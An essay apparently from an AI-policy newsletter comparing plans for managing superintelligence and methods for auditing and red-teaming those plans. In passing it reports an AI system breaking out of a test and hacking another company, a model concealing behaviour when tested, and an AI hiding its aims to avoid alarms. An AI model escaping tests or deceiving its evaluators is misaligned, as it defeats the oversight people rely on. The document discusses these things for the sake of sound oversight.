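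She chose the oven before she looked at the reasons. Someone who favours a pause, a treaty or a race to superintelligence can do the same, and then use motivated path-finding to protect the policy more than the outcome. The signs are that the planner keeps the policy however the premises change, holds rival plans to stricter standards, and defines the goal so that only one policy can reach it.

### Signs that the policy came first

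Kokotajlo gave Lawfare a list of five problems with building superintelligence: loss of control, concentration of power, a third world war, lost jobs, and terrorists with bioweapons. His answer to all of them starts with delay. Delay may be an unusually useful policy, or he may recommend it whatever the problem is. A reader can test this by removing problems from the list and checking whether the policy changes. If job losses were the only worry, a citizens' dividend and slower adoption might be enough, without putting data centres in Mongolia.

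Plan A's supporters partly meet this test. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander says that if AI is on course only for some impressive inventions in the 2040s, he is wrong about everything. The team also asked him to stress that it would recommend going slower or faster if its calculations changed. But a reader of Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's blog, wanted more on what would happen if AI's ability to improve itself stalled. By then a government might have spent years building inspection agencies, and their staff would have reasons to keep the agencies open.

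The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok accuses slowdown advocates of never changing their answer. In an exchange that Mowshowitz quotes, he asked what a pause in 2023 could have taught anyone about making Anthropic's later model Mythos safe. Larsen replied that Plan A would move quickly to AIs as capable as top human experts and pause only then. That corrects Tabarrok's description of the plan, but his question is still a good one for anyone who wanted a pause in 2023. Tabarrok's own rule has a similar problem, because opposing big sacrifices until the risks and solutions are extremely clear would rule out early action whenever the danger becomes clear late.

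Unequal standards can be as simple as unequal detail. One of the Plan A authors explained in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's launch post that the short scenarios for rival plans have less detail and trail off without a definite outcome. Readers therefore see Plan A succeed over more than a decade, but never see how a complete shutdown might turn out. A commenter asked why the shutdown scenario leaves out the enhancement of human intelligence, which some of its supporters consider the main use for the extra decades. The author thought enhancement was less important than they do, and was also reluctant to raise a topic that would upset people. Both reasons may be good, but a shutdown looks more aimless without it. (One author did say in the same discussion that a shutdown might even be better than Plan A.)

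The definition of the goal can also decide which plan wins, and this is harder to notice. If the goal is "no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe", only some kind of halt can meet it. If it is "democracies stay ahead", an equal deal with China is ruled out before anyone examines it, and "no country dominates" rules out winning the race in the same way. A fairer goal would be one that supporters of every plan share, such as a high chance that people in 2060 are alive, free and able to remove their governments. No plan would then win by definition, though supporters would still disagree about how much each part of the goal matters.

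### Self-deception and deliberate misstatement

The baker may sincerely believe everything she says about wood. But if she knew that the oven would cost twice what she told the bank, she would be deceiving the bank. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, calls honest overconfidence "optimism bias" and deliberate distortion "strategic misrepresentation". Promoters compete for money, and a project that looks cheap is more likely to get it, so they have a reason to distort their estimates.

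In a 2002 paper, Flyvbjerg and two colleagues compared the estimated and actual costs of 258 transport projects in 20 countries. Nearly nine in ten cost more than their promoters estimated, and the average overrun was 28 per cent. Estimates had not improved in 70 years. The researchers argued that honest mistakes would have been split more evenly between overestimates and underestimates, and that forecasters would have learned from them, so lying was the better explanation.

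Jonas Eliasson and Mogens Fosgerau showed in 2013 that cost overruns can appear even if nobody lies. Suppose two proposed tunnels would each cost 100, and honest engineers are equally likely to estimate 80 or 120 for each. The government builds whichever looks cheaper. At least one estimate will be 80 in three cases out of four, so three-quarters of the tunnels it builds will go over budget. The same could happen with plans for AI. If readers pass around whichever of twenty plans looks most promising, they will tend to pick one whose authors happened to be too hopeful.

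A wrong estimate is weak evidence of dishonesty. Better evidence would be a private estimate that differs from the public one, or a promoter's repeated use of a figure after learning that it is false. Honest mistakes and dishonesty need different remedies. An honest planner can improve her estimate by looking at how similar projects went, but a dishonest one will pick the similar projects that suit her, so someone else has to choose them and she has to face a penalty for misleading people.

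Advocates also adapt what they say to their audience, which is different from lying. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that his team writes about a race with China because policymakers already think in those terms. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the team moved its account of how people would divide up the galaxies from the main text to the epilogue because it might put off officials in Washington. The team has been open about both choices, but a plan's emphasis still isn't a reliable guide to what its authors consider most important.

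### When people dislike the remedy

Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay (2014) studied what they called solution aversion, in which people doubt that a problem exists because they dislike the proposed remedy. In one experiment, Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees Fahrenheit this century. Some then read about a remedy based on government regulation and others about one based on the free market. Among Republicans, 22 per cent accepted the forecast when the remedy was regulation and 55 per cent when it was the free market. The remedy made no difference to Democrats.

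In another experiment, supporters of gun control were more likely to play down how often violent break-ins happen if the proposed remedy was looser gun laws. So the effect isn't limited to one party, though the experiments were fairly small, with 120 to 188 participants each.

Something similar may affect arguments about superintelligence. Mowshowitz notices that people who equate controls on compute with dictatorship also tend to deny that superintelligence is coming soon. He suspects that some of them reject the forecast because they dislike what it would justify. But their forecast could also shape their view of controls, which look much more oppressive to someone who thinks they would prevent nothing. Researchers could test whether the remedy affects belief in the forecast by giving people the same evidence about AI and randomly varying whether the proposed remedy is a treaty or better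 products from private companies.

None of this shows that a plan is wrong. The baker who loves wood-fired ovens may have found the best oven, and a salesman may be right that the old one is about to break. A motive is a reason to give less weight to claims that depend on a person's word, such as "I looked into the alternatives", but it matters much less for claims that anyone can check. Nearly everyone in this debate has some motive. Company executives want to keep building, campaigners have spent years asking for a halt, and scenario writers want people to adopt their scenario.

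### The same questions for five plans

A reader can limit the effect of her own preferences by writing down one set of questions before looking at any of the plans:

1. What do the plan's supporters assume that rivals will do?
2. How much time do they think they have, and how much do they need?
3. What technology has to work?
4. Who will try to defeat the plan, and what stops them?
5. What would persuade its supporters to choose another plan?

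#### A pause: MIRI's draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes halting progress towards superintelligence, for decades if necessary. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban anyone from using more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations to train a model, and would monitor training above 10<sup>22</sup>. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the upper limit. People could keep using existing models, and companies could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars. But nobody could hold computing power equal to more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

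The coalition would also ban research that could lead to superintelligence. Scher and colleagues say this is necessary because better algorithms reduce the operations needed for a given level of capability to about a third of the previous year's number. At that rate, in a little over four years a developer could match a model at the upper limit with only 10<sup>22</sup> operations, few enough to escape monitoring. They expect enforcement to be feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research. Governments would watch these people through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. This looks like the hardest part of the plan, because research ideas are much easier to hide than data centres.

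They admit that a new kind of AI that needed few chips would defeat the agreement, and that a secret state project might too. They don't think either government is worried enough to sign yet, so they suggest starting with transparency measures and building up. Their best reply to critics who would prefer a shorter pause is that leaders who have prepared for a long halt can end it early. They tell those who would wait for clearer danger that nobody can reliably predict when an AI will become dangerous. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors would have to control how people run it as well as how they train the next one.

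They hold rival plans to a strict standard, calling a 10 per cent chance of extinction unacceptable. That would probably rule out Plan A by its authors' own estimates. But in the main text they don't estimate the chance that their own agreement fails, and say only that this is hard to predict. A halt with a 30 per cent chance of collapsing into a worse race might not meet their standard either. They do better on the fifth question, because they list conditions for lifting the halt. These include a field of alignment research with years of success behind it and expert agreement that its methods would work on superintelligence.

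#### A treaty: Plan A and its alternatives

Plan A compares its US-China slowdown with four alternatives, which Kokotajlo described to Lawfare. Under Plan D, companies race as fast as possible. Under Plan C, "burn the lead", the United States slows down by a few months for safety but still tries to finish ahead of China. Kokotajlo puts the American lead at about six months. Under Plan B, the United States also slows China down against its will, by anything from strict export controls to cyberattacks or even military strikes. Besides Plan A, only Plan S, "shut it all down", involves a deal.

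Plan A's authors ask critics to compare it with real alternatives rather than a "hazy but pleasant fantasy", Algorism reports. The request is fair, but the authors also chose the alternatives. Kokotajlo acknowledged that their list leaves some out, such as America restraining itself and hoping that China follows. The list also omits a government takeover of AI companies, which a commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thought candidates might promise. One participant in the launch discussion would limit chips more than algorithms, and thinks this alone could often gain 15 to 30 years.

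Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, used the same letters for an earlier set of plans, ranked by how much political will they need. Plan A needs the most and involves a decade of international cooperation. Plan B gives researchers one to three years with the US government's help, Plan C relies on a leading company's head start of two to nine months, and Plan D has a small team inside a company doing what it can with limited compute. These plans are for different circumstances, so someone could prepare for several without favouring one. In the 2026 version, the letters stand for choices a president could make, which makes it easier to treat the plans as competing causes.

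The choice between Plan A and Plan S depends partly on whether waiting helps. In the AI Futures Project's launch discussion, a supporter of dismantling the chip industry argued that the world might become more peaceful over the next century by as much as Europe has since 1926. A pause would then be useful even if nobody solved alignment during it. He thinks that if the deal broke down, rebuilding the industry would take 10 to 20 years, long enough to negotiate another deal. The author who worries about secret projects under such a deal imagined one getting close to automating AI research in 2040 while talks about restarting AI dragged on.

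In July 2026, an OpenAI system broke out of a test and hacked into another company's systems. In response, Kokotajlo raised his estimate of the chance that governments will choose Plan A from 15 to 18 per cent and cut his estimate for Plan D from 30 to 20, according to the host of Lawfare's podcast. He didn't change his view of which plan governments should choose. Evidence that alignment takes only a few months ought to move that view towards Plan C, and evidence that near-human AIs can't be controlled ought to move it towards Plan S.

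#### Technical agendas

In July 2023, OpenAI set a goal of solving the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. It planned to build an AI about as good as a human alignment researcher, then use large amounts of compute to run many copies. It promised the project, called Superalignment, a fifth of the compute it had already secured. OpenAI chose the deadline because it believed superintelligence could arrive within the decade. No one had solved a comparable problem, so OpenAI had no record from which to estimate how long this one would take.

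OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, said the team had struggled to get compute and that the company had prioritized products over safety. So the plan's most effective opponents were inside the company, where other teams wanted the same chips. The team never finished its attempt, so the disbanding doesn't show that the problem would have taken longer than four years. In December 2026, the July 2027 deadline was still seven months away.

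Many researchers still hope that AIs will do much of the work on alignment. Scher and colleagues concede that this might work if companies were far more cautious than they are today, but object that early systems may be neither trustworthy nor capable enough. More capable systems would be more likely to solve the problem but also more dangerous to build. Supporters can reply that any plan short of a permanent ban needs somebody to solve alignment, and that human researchers alone might take many decades.

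Anthropic's goal concerns interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. In April 2025, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company wanted interpretability to detect most problems in models reliably by 2027. It isn't obvious how anyone would know when the company had succeeded, because nobody can count the problems they haven't found. Researchers can test detection by hiding a known fault in a model and seeing who finds it. When Anthropic did this in early 2025, three of four teams found the fault, and the fourth lacked access to the model's internals and training data. But a planted fault may be easier to find than one the model learned by itself.

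A commenter on the AI Futures Project's suggestions for further work describes an Anthropic paper from July 2026 in which researchers switched off the parts of a model that represent whether someone is testing it. This exposed behaviour that the model had concealed, but the researchers could inspect less than a tenth of the model's activity in this way. Finding some hidden behaviour is useful, but an auditor who sees so little of the activity can't say that most problems are gone.

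Another of Anthropic's technical plans better addresses the question about changing course. Researchers audit a model while they are building it, and if they find misalignment, they go back to an earlier stage and try again. If they keep failing in the same ways, they are supposed to change plans and explain why alignment looks intractable. A stricter version would set in advance how many failures require a change of plan, since a company in a race will always have a reason to try once more.

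#### Leading the race

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed an "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would build powerful AI quickly, secure its supply of chips and keep chips from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority, and share AI's benefits with countries that supported it. As more countries joined, the remaining rivals would eventually do better to stop competing than to continue.

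Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, called this a delusion in a reply that October. He argued that people are closer to building AI that outperforms them than to knowing how to control it. The winning country would therefore lose control to its own machines, so he called the contest a "suicide race". He would have each government set binding safety standards for its own companies, as governments do for medicines. China's leaders would have a selfish reason to do this, because they don't want to lose power to an AI either. Companies could still build tools for medicine, science and other purposes if they could show that people would stay in control of them.

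Amodei's best reply is that a lead gives developers time for safety work. He argued in 2025 that if democracies were clearly ahead, they could use some of their lead to get interpretability working before they built the most powerful systems. Whether they could do this and stay ahead depends on how long the work takes. If America is six months ahead and the work takes four, it can do the work and still finish first. If the work takes a year, America must either skip half of it or let China pass. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that it would probably take more than a year, because developers may have to stop and redo their work several times on the way to superintelligence. If he is right, a six-month lead is too short to do all the safety work and still finish first.

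Tegmark also has to explain why every government would set strict standards at about the same time. The Foresight Institute has published a scenario in which the world relies on AI tools with limited ability to act on their own. According to its report, nearly every expert it interviewed preferred such a future, at least in the near term. But one commenter surveyed members of the Effective Altruism Forum and found only one vote in 39 for banning AI agents. The commenter's question differed in that it seemed to imply a permanent ban, but the contrast shows how much apparent expert support can depend on who is asked and how.

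Critics of racing can also misdescribe it. Kokotajlo suggested to Lawfare that Amodei had more or less written that America would use superintelligence to undermine rival governments. If he meant the entente essay, he overstated it, since Amodei wrote about military superiority and isolating adversaries until they accept a bargain. Company leaders have also moved away from racing at full speed. Kokotajlo said OpenAI and Anthropic had in effect endorsed a petition by a thousand AI company employees who want governments to be able to slow AI development. In November 2026, Anthropic delayed training its next model.

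#### Muddling through

Some critics reject grand plans altogether. Krier, who now works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, thinks societies do best by trial and error, with precautions for a few risks such as biological weapons. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* quotes him as saying that good government strategies keep options open, while step-by-step plans for a whole economy resemble the worst kinds of central planning. He also doubts that superintelligence will arrive as a sudden, uncontrollable leap. Tabarrok adds that companies want their products to be well behaved, so progress on alignment should continue as models improve.

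This position is well supported, because people learned to handle electricity, cars and aeroplanes largely by making mistakes and fixing them. But they could see the mistakes, and enough people survived to fix them. If an AI hid its aims, as Kokotajlo fears one might, people might neither see the mistake nor survive to fix it. Customers will pay for an AI that seems well behaved, so the market rewards real alignment only as far as someone can tell it from pretence.

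Plan A also argues that it gives muddling through the best chance of working. It says the other plans leave people a few months at most to try out ideas on alignment, while it gives them ten years. Krier could accept this and still object to the powers governments would need to provide those years. His case would be stronger if he described how trial and error might go over the next five years, including who would notice a dangerous mistake and what they would do about it. Mowshowitz thinks that even people who expect to muddle through should work out their next options in advance. Planners who want to keep options open also have to check which ones will still exist in 2029.

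### The assumptions side by side

| Plan | Rivals | Time | Technology | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause (MIRI's draft) | The US and China both agree to halt, and bring in other countries | The halt starts before AI can automate AI research and can last for decades | Advanced AI keeps needing many special chips, which inspectors can find | Spies, sanctions and perhaps force stop secret projects and outsiders |
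| Treaty (Plan A) | Both accept inspection and a near-tie | A deal starts in 2029 and lasts about a decade | Monitoring works, and people can safely use near-human AIs for alignment research | Secret projects stay behind, and each side would destroy new data centres if the deal broke |
| Technical agendas | Competitors don't force an early release | The methods work by about 2027, before AI becomes too capable | AIs can do alignment research, or people can see most problems inside a model | Product teams leave enough compute, and models can't fool the tests |
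| Leading (entente) | They fall behind and accept terms without starting a war | The lead is long enough to spend part of it on safety | Alignment takes months, and chip controls work | Smuggling and copying stay limited, and the winners don't abuse their power |
| Muddling through | Competition spreads power instead of causing a reckless race | Harm grows slowly enough for people to respond | Mistakes are visible and reversible | Existing laws, customers and courts restrain companies and governments |

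Much of the disagreement is about how long alignment will take to solve. Muddling through can work if ordinary product development solves it. If it takes a few extra months, a country with a modest lead might manage, and if it takes several years, there is a good case for Plan A. If it takes fifty years, only a very long halt would be enough. A commentator whom Mowshowitz mentions points out that Plan A requires alignment to be hard enough to justify a deal but easy enough to solve before the deal falls apart. Every other plan in the table also works best within some range of difficulty.

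A simple test for policy-first planning is to ask a plan's supporter how long she thinks alignment will take, and what she would recommend if it took a tenth as long or ten times as long. If she expects it to take five years and supports Plan A, she should be willing to consider Plan C if it would take six months, and Plan S if it would take fifty years. If she recommends Plan A in all three cases, her recommendation doesn't depend on her estimate.

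The Foresight Institute has made such changes of mind a little easier. Along with its scenario about AI tools, it published one about decentralised technology for defence against threats such as pandemics and cyberattacks. It then posted questions about milestones in both scenarios on Metaculus, a forecasting site. Supporters of either future can check whether its milestones are being met and whether outside forecasters expect them to be. This makes it harder to keep recommending a route that events no longer follow, though it doesn't show which future is better.

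### Triggers agreed in advance

In comments that Mowshowitz reproduces, Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, says he would side with Plan A's critics if he were confident that AI was a normal technology, and would be closer to its authors if he were confident that superintelligence would arrive by 2030. He isn't confident of either. He finds Plan A naive about cooperation, but thinks its critics are just as naive if they assume that the arrival of superintelligence will go well by default. He hasn't seen a plan for it that isn't naive, so he is inclined to be generous towards people who try to write one.

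For now, Buterin supports work that would be useful in both worlds, such as preparing for pandemics and making computers more secure. Mowshowitz agrees this is worth doing but says it wouldn't be enough if superintelligence were close. For the larger decision, Buterin proposes that both camps agree now on events that would show AI had become dangerous, such as a super-pandemic, unemployment above 25 per cent, or an incident with killer drones. If enough of them happened within an agreed period, everyone would become much more open to a slowdown. Both camps could accept this because the worriers expect the events to happen and the critics don't.

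Suppose, using invented figures, that a critic thinks the triggers have a 10 per cent chance of occurring and a worrier thinks they have a 60 per cent chance. Until they occur, the worrier stops campaigning for smaller restrictions, so the critic gains 5 and the worrier loses 5. If they occur, there is a slowdown, so the critic loses 30 and the worrier gains 30. The critic expects to gain 5 − 0.1 × 30 = 2, and the worrier expects to gain 0.6 × 30 − 5 = 13. As in a bet, both expect to gain because they disagree about the odds. In the race between two governments, by contrast, disagreement about who would win could make a deal impossible.

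As with any bet, the loser may refuse to honour it. Mowshowitz likes the idea in theory but asks who could make such an agreement and why anyone would keep it. He points out that people have often rushed past events they once considered obvious red lines. A law that took effect automatically would be harder to ignore than a promise, but a legislature could still repeal it.

The triggers also have to come before companies build the systems that a slowdown is meant to prevent. A pandemic or mass unemployment might come too late, and an AI hiding its aims would try not to set off any alarm. Some of Buterin's examples could also happen for reasons unrelated to AI. A pandemic could be natural, and a deep recession could push unemployment above 25 per cent. A better trigger might be the share of AI research that a company's systems complete without human help. That share could rise before any disaster,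 and the two camps probably disagree about how fast it will. Companies would have to let outsiders measure it, since the company closest to the limit would have the strongest reason to underreport it.

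## Organising an outside audit or red team

Planners, like companies, have trouble evaluating their own work, because the people who know a plan best also have the most reason to find it sound. The two bakers could study their calendar all spring without noticing that they haven't budgeted for flour, while a friend who runs a café might ask about it within minutes. Outsiders can audit a plan by checking whether its claims have support, or red-team it by trying to make it fail.

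A reviewer with a few weeks could use five methods, in the order listed in the table. Those that take the least work come first because their results show where to apply the more laborious ones.

| Method | What reviewers do | What it is good at finding | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key-assumptions check | List everything that must be true for the plan to work | Conditions that nobody wrote down | How likely each one is to fail |
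| Assumption-based planning | Pick the assumptions that could sink the plan, and prepare for their failure | Missing warning signs and fallbacks | Anything that isn't on the list |
| Premortem | Suppose that the plan has failed and write down why | Doubts that people have kept to themselves | Which of the doubts are right |
| Role-played exercise | Act for the rivals and try to win | Replies that the planner didn't expect | Slow changes over many years |
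| Independent recalculation | Work out one decisive number again | Errors in evidence or arithmetic | Whatever the number doesn't measure |

### From assumptions to warning signs

American intelligence analysts use the key-assumptions check on their own forecasts. For each assumption, they ask why they believe it, what could make it false, and whether it used to be true but may no longer be. This catches background conditions that a list of steps leaves out.

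A commenter on the AI Futures Project's suggestions for further work pointed out that Plan A assumes AI will go on running on chips like today's. The commenter expects analog hardware, which computes with physical quantities such as voltages instead of digits, to gain ground between about 2030 and 2035. It might then run a model as good as today's best for one user on about 20 watts. This forecast is speculative, but the scenario's inspectors would miss such machines because they look for chip purchases and heavy electricity use.

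Assumption-based planning, which James Dewar and colleagues at the RAND Corporation developed for the US Army, starts from a list like this. The reviewer keeps only the load-bearing assumptions that could plausibly fail during the life of the plan. For each, she names a signpost (an event that would show the assumption failing), an action that would make the assumption more likely to hold, and a hedge in case it fails. If the bakers assume that the landlord will sign in April, their signpost might be not having a draft lease from him by 15 March. They could offer him a bigger deposit and, as a hedge, keep talking to the owner of another shop.

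A signpost is useful only if it appears while the hedge is still available. "China expels the auditors" is a poor signpost for Plan A, because by then American companies would have published years of research. "Auditors wait longer for access each quarter" would appear earlier. Support for both methods comes mostly from users' experience, and there is little experimental evidence that they improve plans.

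### What a premortem changes

In a premortem, a method developed by the psychologist Gary Klein, everyone imagines that the plan has failed badly and spends a few minutes writing down why, before any discussion. People who would hesitate to criticise a colleague's plan can do it here because they have been asked to.

In a 2007 article in *Harvard Business Review*, Klein wrote that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30 per cent better at finding the right reasons for it. He cited a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington, which didn't test whether the reasons were right. The researchers asked people to explain events presented as past or future, and as certain or only possible. People who treated the event as certain gave fuller explanations, with more specific happenings in them. Moving it into the past made little difference by itself. So a reviewer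 should ask "The deal collapsed in 2034. Why?" and not "Why might the deal collapse?", and can expect a longer list of reasons, though not necessarily a more accurate one.

Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins measured confidence instead. In their 2010 experiment, 178 people judged a plan for handling an H1N1 flu epidemic. Some did a premortem, some criticised the plan freely, some listed pros and cons, some listed only cons, and a control group did none of these. The premortem lowered confidence in the plan the most. But nobody carried out the plan, so the experiment couldn't show whether the lower confidence was more accurate.

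Imagining that a plan has failed tends to make failure seem more likely, so a team's drop in confidence after the exercise may not be justified. The drop would help an overconfident team but mislead one that was already too pessimistic. Plan A gives itself at most a 15 per cent chance of adoption, so its team would probably gain more from the list of reasons for failure than from a further drop in confidence. A reviewer can measure that gain by counting the reasons that don't appear in the plan's supplements, and then the ones that lead the team to change something.

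### Acting for the rivals

Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong (2011) compared two ways of predicting what people in a conflict will do. Naval postgraduate students and undergraduates read about nine real conflicts and tried to predict the decisions by thinking through how each side saw the situation. The naval students were right 31 per cent of the time and the undergraduates 33 per cent, compared with 28 per cent for guessing. When groups of students role-played the two sides and interacted with each other, their decisions matched the real ones 60 per cent of the time.

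This is a good reason to have people bargain over Plan A instead of asking one China specialist to imagine Beijing's view. But both researchers already favoured role-playing, and their cases included disputes such as a pay claim and a hostile takeover. It's unclear how well the method works for an agreement that has to last ten years.

Kokotajlo's team has run its own exercises, but the ones that tested Plan A began with an informal deal in place. An outside exercise could start a year earlier, without a deal, and score the people playing China only on what China gains. The move-and-reply questions could supply some opening moves, but the players should be free to ignore them, since the organisers need to see moves they hadn't thought of.

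### Recalculating one number

The last method is worth the trouble only for a number that could change the decision. For the bakers, that number might be how many loaves they must sell each day to pay the rent. If they estimate 150 and an accountant calculates 160, their decision stays the same, but if she calculates 400, they should look for a cheaper shop.

For example, Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it would delay its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress gives a median delay to dangerous AI of only two to three days, about 6 per cent of the six weeks the announcement suggests. The announcement postpones one training run, while the rest of the company's research continues. Lifland thinks the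 model slightly underestimates the delay.

Another Anthropic promise sounds smaller but does better in the same model. As an experiment, the company said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop stronger ones. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept this up as AI took over research, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later.

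Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, also ran the AI Futures Project's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. These figures fit Lifland's reasonably well, given that superintelligence comes after the milestones he used. But two groups using the same model can agree and both be wrong. For example, research might slow down more than the model assumes when scientists have to use a two-month-old AI. A fully independent check would need a different model, or records of how research went at a company that waited.

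Amodei hoped to gain an extra year or two before critical capabilities, which he had argued could greatly reduce the risk. In their result, a 60-day wait gains 2.1 days of delay for each day of waiting. At that rate, gaining a full year would take a wait of about 174 days. The real figure is probably higher, because the gain per day falls as the wait gets longer (it is 2.6 days for a 14-day wait).

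Lifland helped to write Plan A and wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, so he has a motive to find Anthropic's delay trivial. This matters less because other people can run the model, and he says himself that it errs slightly in his favour. The more serious limit is that Anthropic wanted the six weeks for work on security and alignment, and the model doesn't show whether that work will succeed. The estimate of two or three days is a good answer to someone who says the delay gains a lot of time, but it doesn't settle whether the delay was worthwhile.

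### What unpublished material adds

Outside reviewers can't recalculate a figure that a company keeps secret. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, but it removed parts of the report before publishing it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, relied only on the internal version. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models weren't capable enough to do such harm, and much less because of its safeguards or alignment training. Examples missing from the public version also made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

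Someone who read only the public report could have reached the same verdict for the wrong reason. Getting the reason right matters for the next model, which will be more capable but may have the same monitoring.

In November, METR reviewed another part of the same report with far more access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold for automated research.

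METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative because, Anthropic said, it could help other developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Most readers therefore can't check the reasons for METR's conclusions, and have to rely on METR's judgment rather than on Anthropic's word alone.

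For Plan A, the closest equivalent would be access to the notes from the team's hundred or so exercises, its discarded drafts and the calculations behind its estimates. A reviewer could use the notes to count the exercises in which leaders suddenly tried to shut everything down, and to check whether the organisers had nudged them to do so. No trade secrets seem to be at stake, so the team could grant this access more easily than Anthropic could.

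### Who pays, who chooses and who publishes

The AI Futures Project employed Richard Ngo as a part-time consultant for about a year, mostly to criticise its work and suggest improvements. The team acted on some of his objections and asked him to publish the rest alongside the scenario on launch day, which suggests that it wanted serious criticism. He told readers about the payment and warned them not to treat him as fully unbiased. He objected mainly to the scenario's mixture of forecast and advice, its focus on a race with China, and its prediction of a sudden leap in AI capability.

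Payment by itself is therefore a poor test of independence. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1, another Anthropic model, without pay, but Anthropic could edit the summary. The rules on publication have varied a good deal:

| Review in 2026 | What reviewers saw | What the other side could do | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ngo on Plan A, July | Drafts | Ignore him; it didn't review his post before publication | Accepted some objections and invited him to publish the rest |
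| METR on Mythos 5.1, September | 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire, an interview and ten working days with the model | Review and edit the text | METR approved the final wording |
| METR on misalignment, October | The internal risk report | Redact the review or stop its publication | Redacted nothing; minor edits left the conclusions unchanged |
| METR on automated research, November | The private report and a large amount of other data | Redact non-public information, though METR could say that it had | Redacted most of the key evidence in the accompanying assessment |

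Readers learn more about what they can't see under the November terms, although these look worse at first because so much is missing. Under the October terms, Anthropic could have stopped a damning review, and nobody outside might have known it existed.

Whoever chooses the critics can also shape the result. In 2001, Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared groups in which one member really disagreed with the majority with groups in which someone was assigned to disagree as a devil's advocate. Groups with a real dissenter thought of more and better solutions than groups with any of the three versions of the devil's advocate role they tested. In a related experiment that year, Nemeth and other colleagues found that a devil's advocate could prompt people to think of more arguments for what they already believed. These were small groups working on set problems, and the researchers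 judged ideas, not how a plan turned out. Still, the findings give planners a reason to hire someone like Ngo, who rejects parts of the plan, before asking a loyal colleague to play devil's advocate.

A reviewer who sincerely disagrees with a plan may still lack the expertise to test it. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's post told the team to ask robot designers, semiconductor engineers and construction engineers for timelines, arguing that the team understood software but not physical production. Planners are unlikely to think of every expert who could find flaws in their plan, so it would help to let known opponents choose some of the reviewers.

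Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR fails such tests, citing, among other evidence, METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. An accountant with ties that close might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges adds that METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company can't take away. Karpf (2026) makes a similar point in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* about Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors, who have an effect because a government can punish the bank.

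Both are right that METR can't make Anthropic stop anything, but it can still supply information, and its ties to Anthropic haven't kept it from reaching unwelcome conclusions. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February 2026 report, METR says that Anthropic did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. A finding that threatened a profitable release would be a harder test, because METR has so far mostly agreed that the risk was low, and Anthropic has had little reason to resist.

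The best evidence that planners wanted criticism is how they respond to it. In May 2026, METR (2026) released both its original review of the February report and an updated one, with an appendix so readers could see how the two differed. It also said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report. In the pilot that led to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), both sides revised their documents several times before publication. That probably improved the documents, but it also makes it harder to tell how good the first drafts were.

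Plan A has the same gap. Readers know that Ngo advised the team to remove the later dates and that the team kept them, but they don't know which of his suggestions it accepted. A short log of each objection, the team's answer and any change to the text would fix this.

### Displays and hostile reviewers

In the summer of 2002, the American military held a war game called Millennium Challenge, which cost about $250 million. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the enemy side. He sent orders by motorcycle messenger so that nobody could intercept them, then attacked with missiles and small boats and sank 16 warships in the simulation. The organisers refloated the fleet, which was defensible because thousands of real troops still had to practise their parts. But they then restricted what Van Riper's side could do, and he gave up his command in protest. A report that gave only the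 final result, an American win, would have left out the weaknesses in the plan.

Organisers can quietly turn a review into a display by scheduling it after the plan can no longer change, or by letting reviewers test only the parts that the planners are sure of. A planner can guard against this by writing down beforehand what result would make her change the plan, and by publishing the review's rules along with its outcome.

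Red teams can also err by overestimating a threat. In 1976, the CIA invited outside experts to challenge its estimates of Soviet power. Most members of the panel on Soviet aims, part of what became known as Team B, already thought the agency was too relaxed about the Soviet threat. The panel predicted that the Soviet Union would have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, roughly twice as many as it actually had. When the panel found no sign of a new kind of Soviet submarine detector, it suggested that the Soviets might have deployed one in secret.

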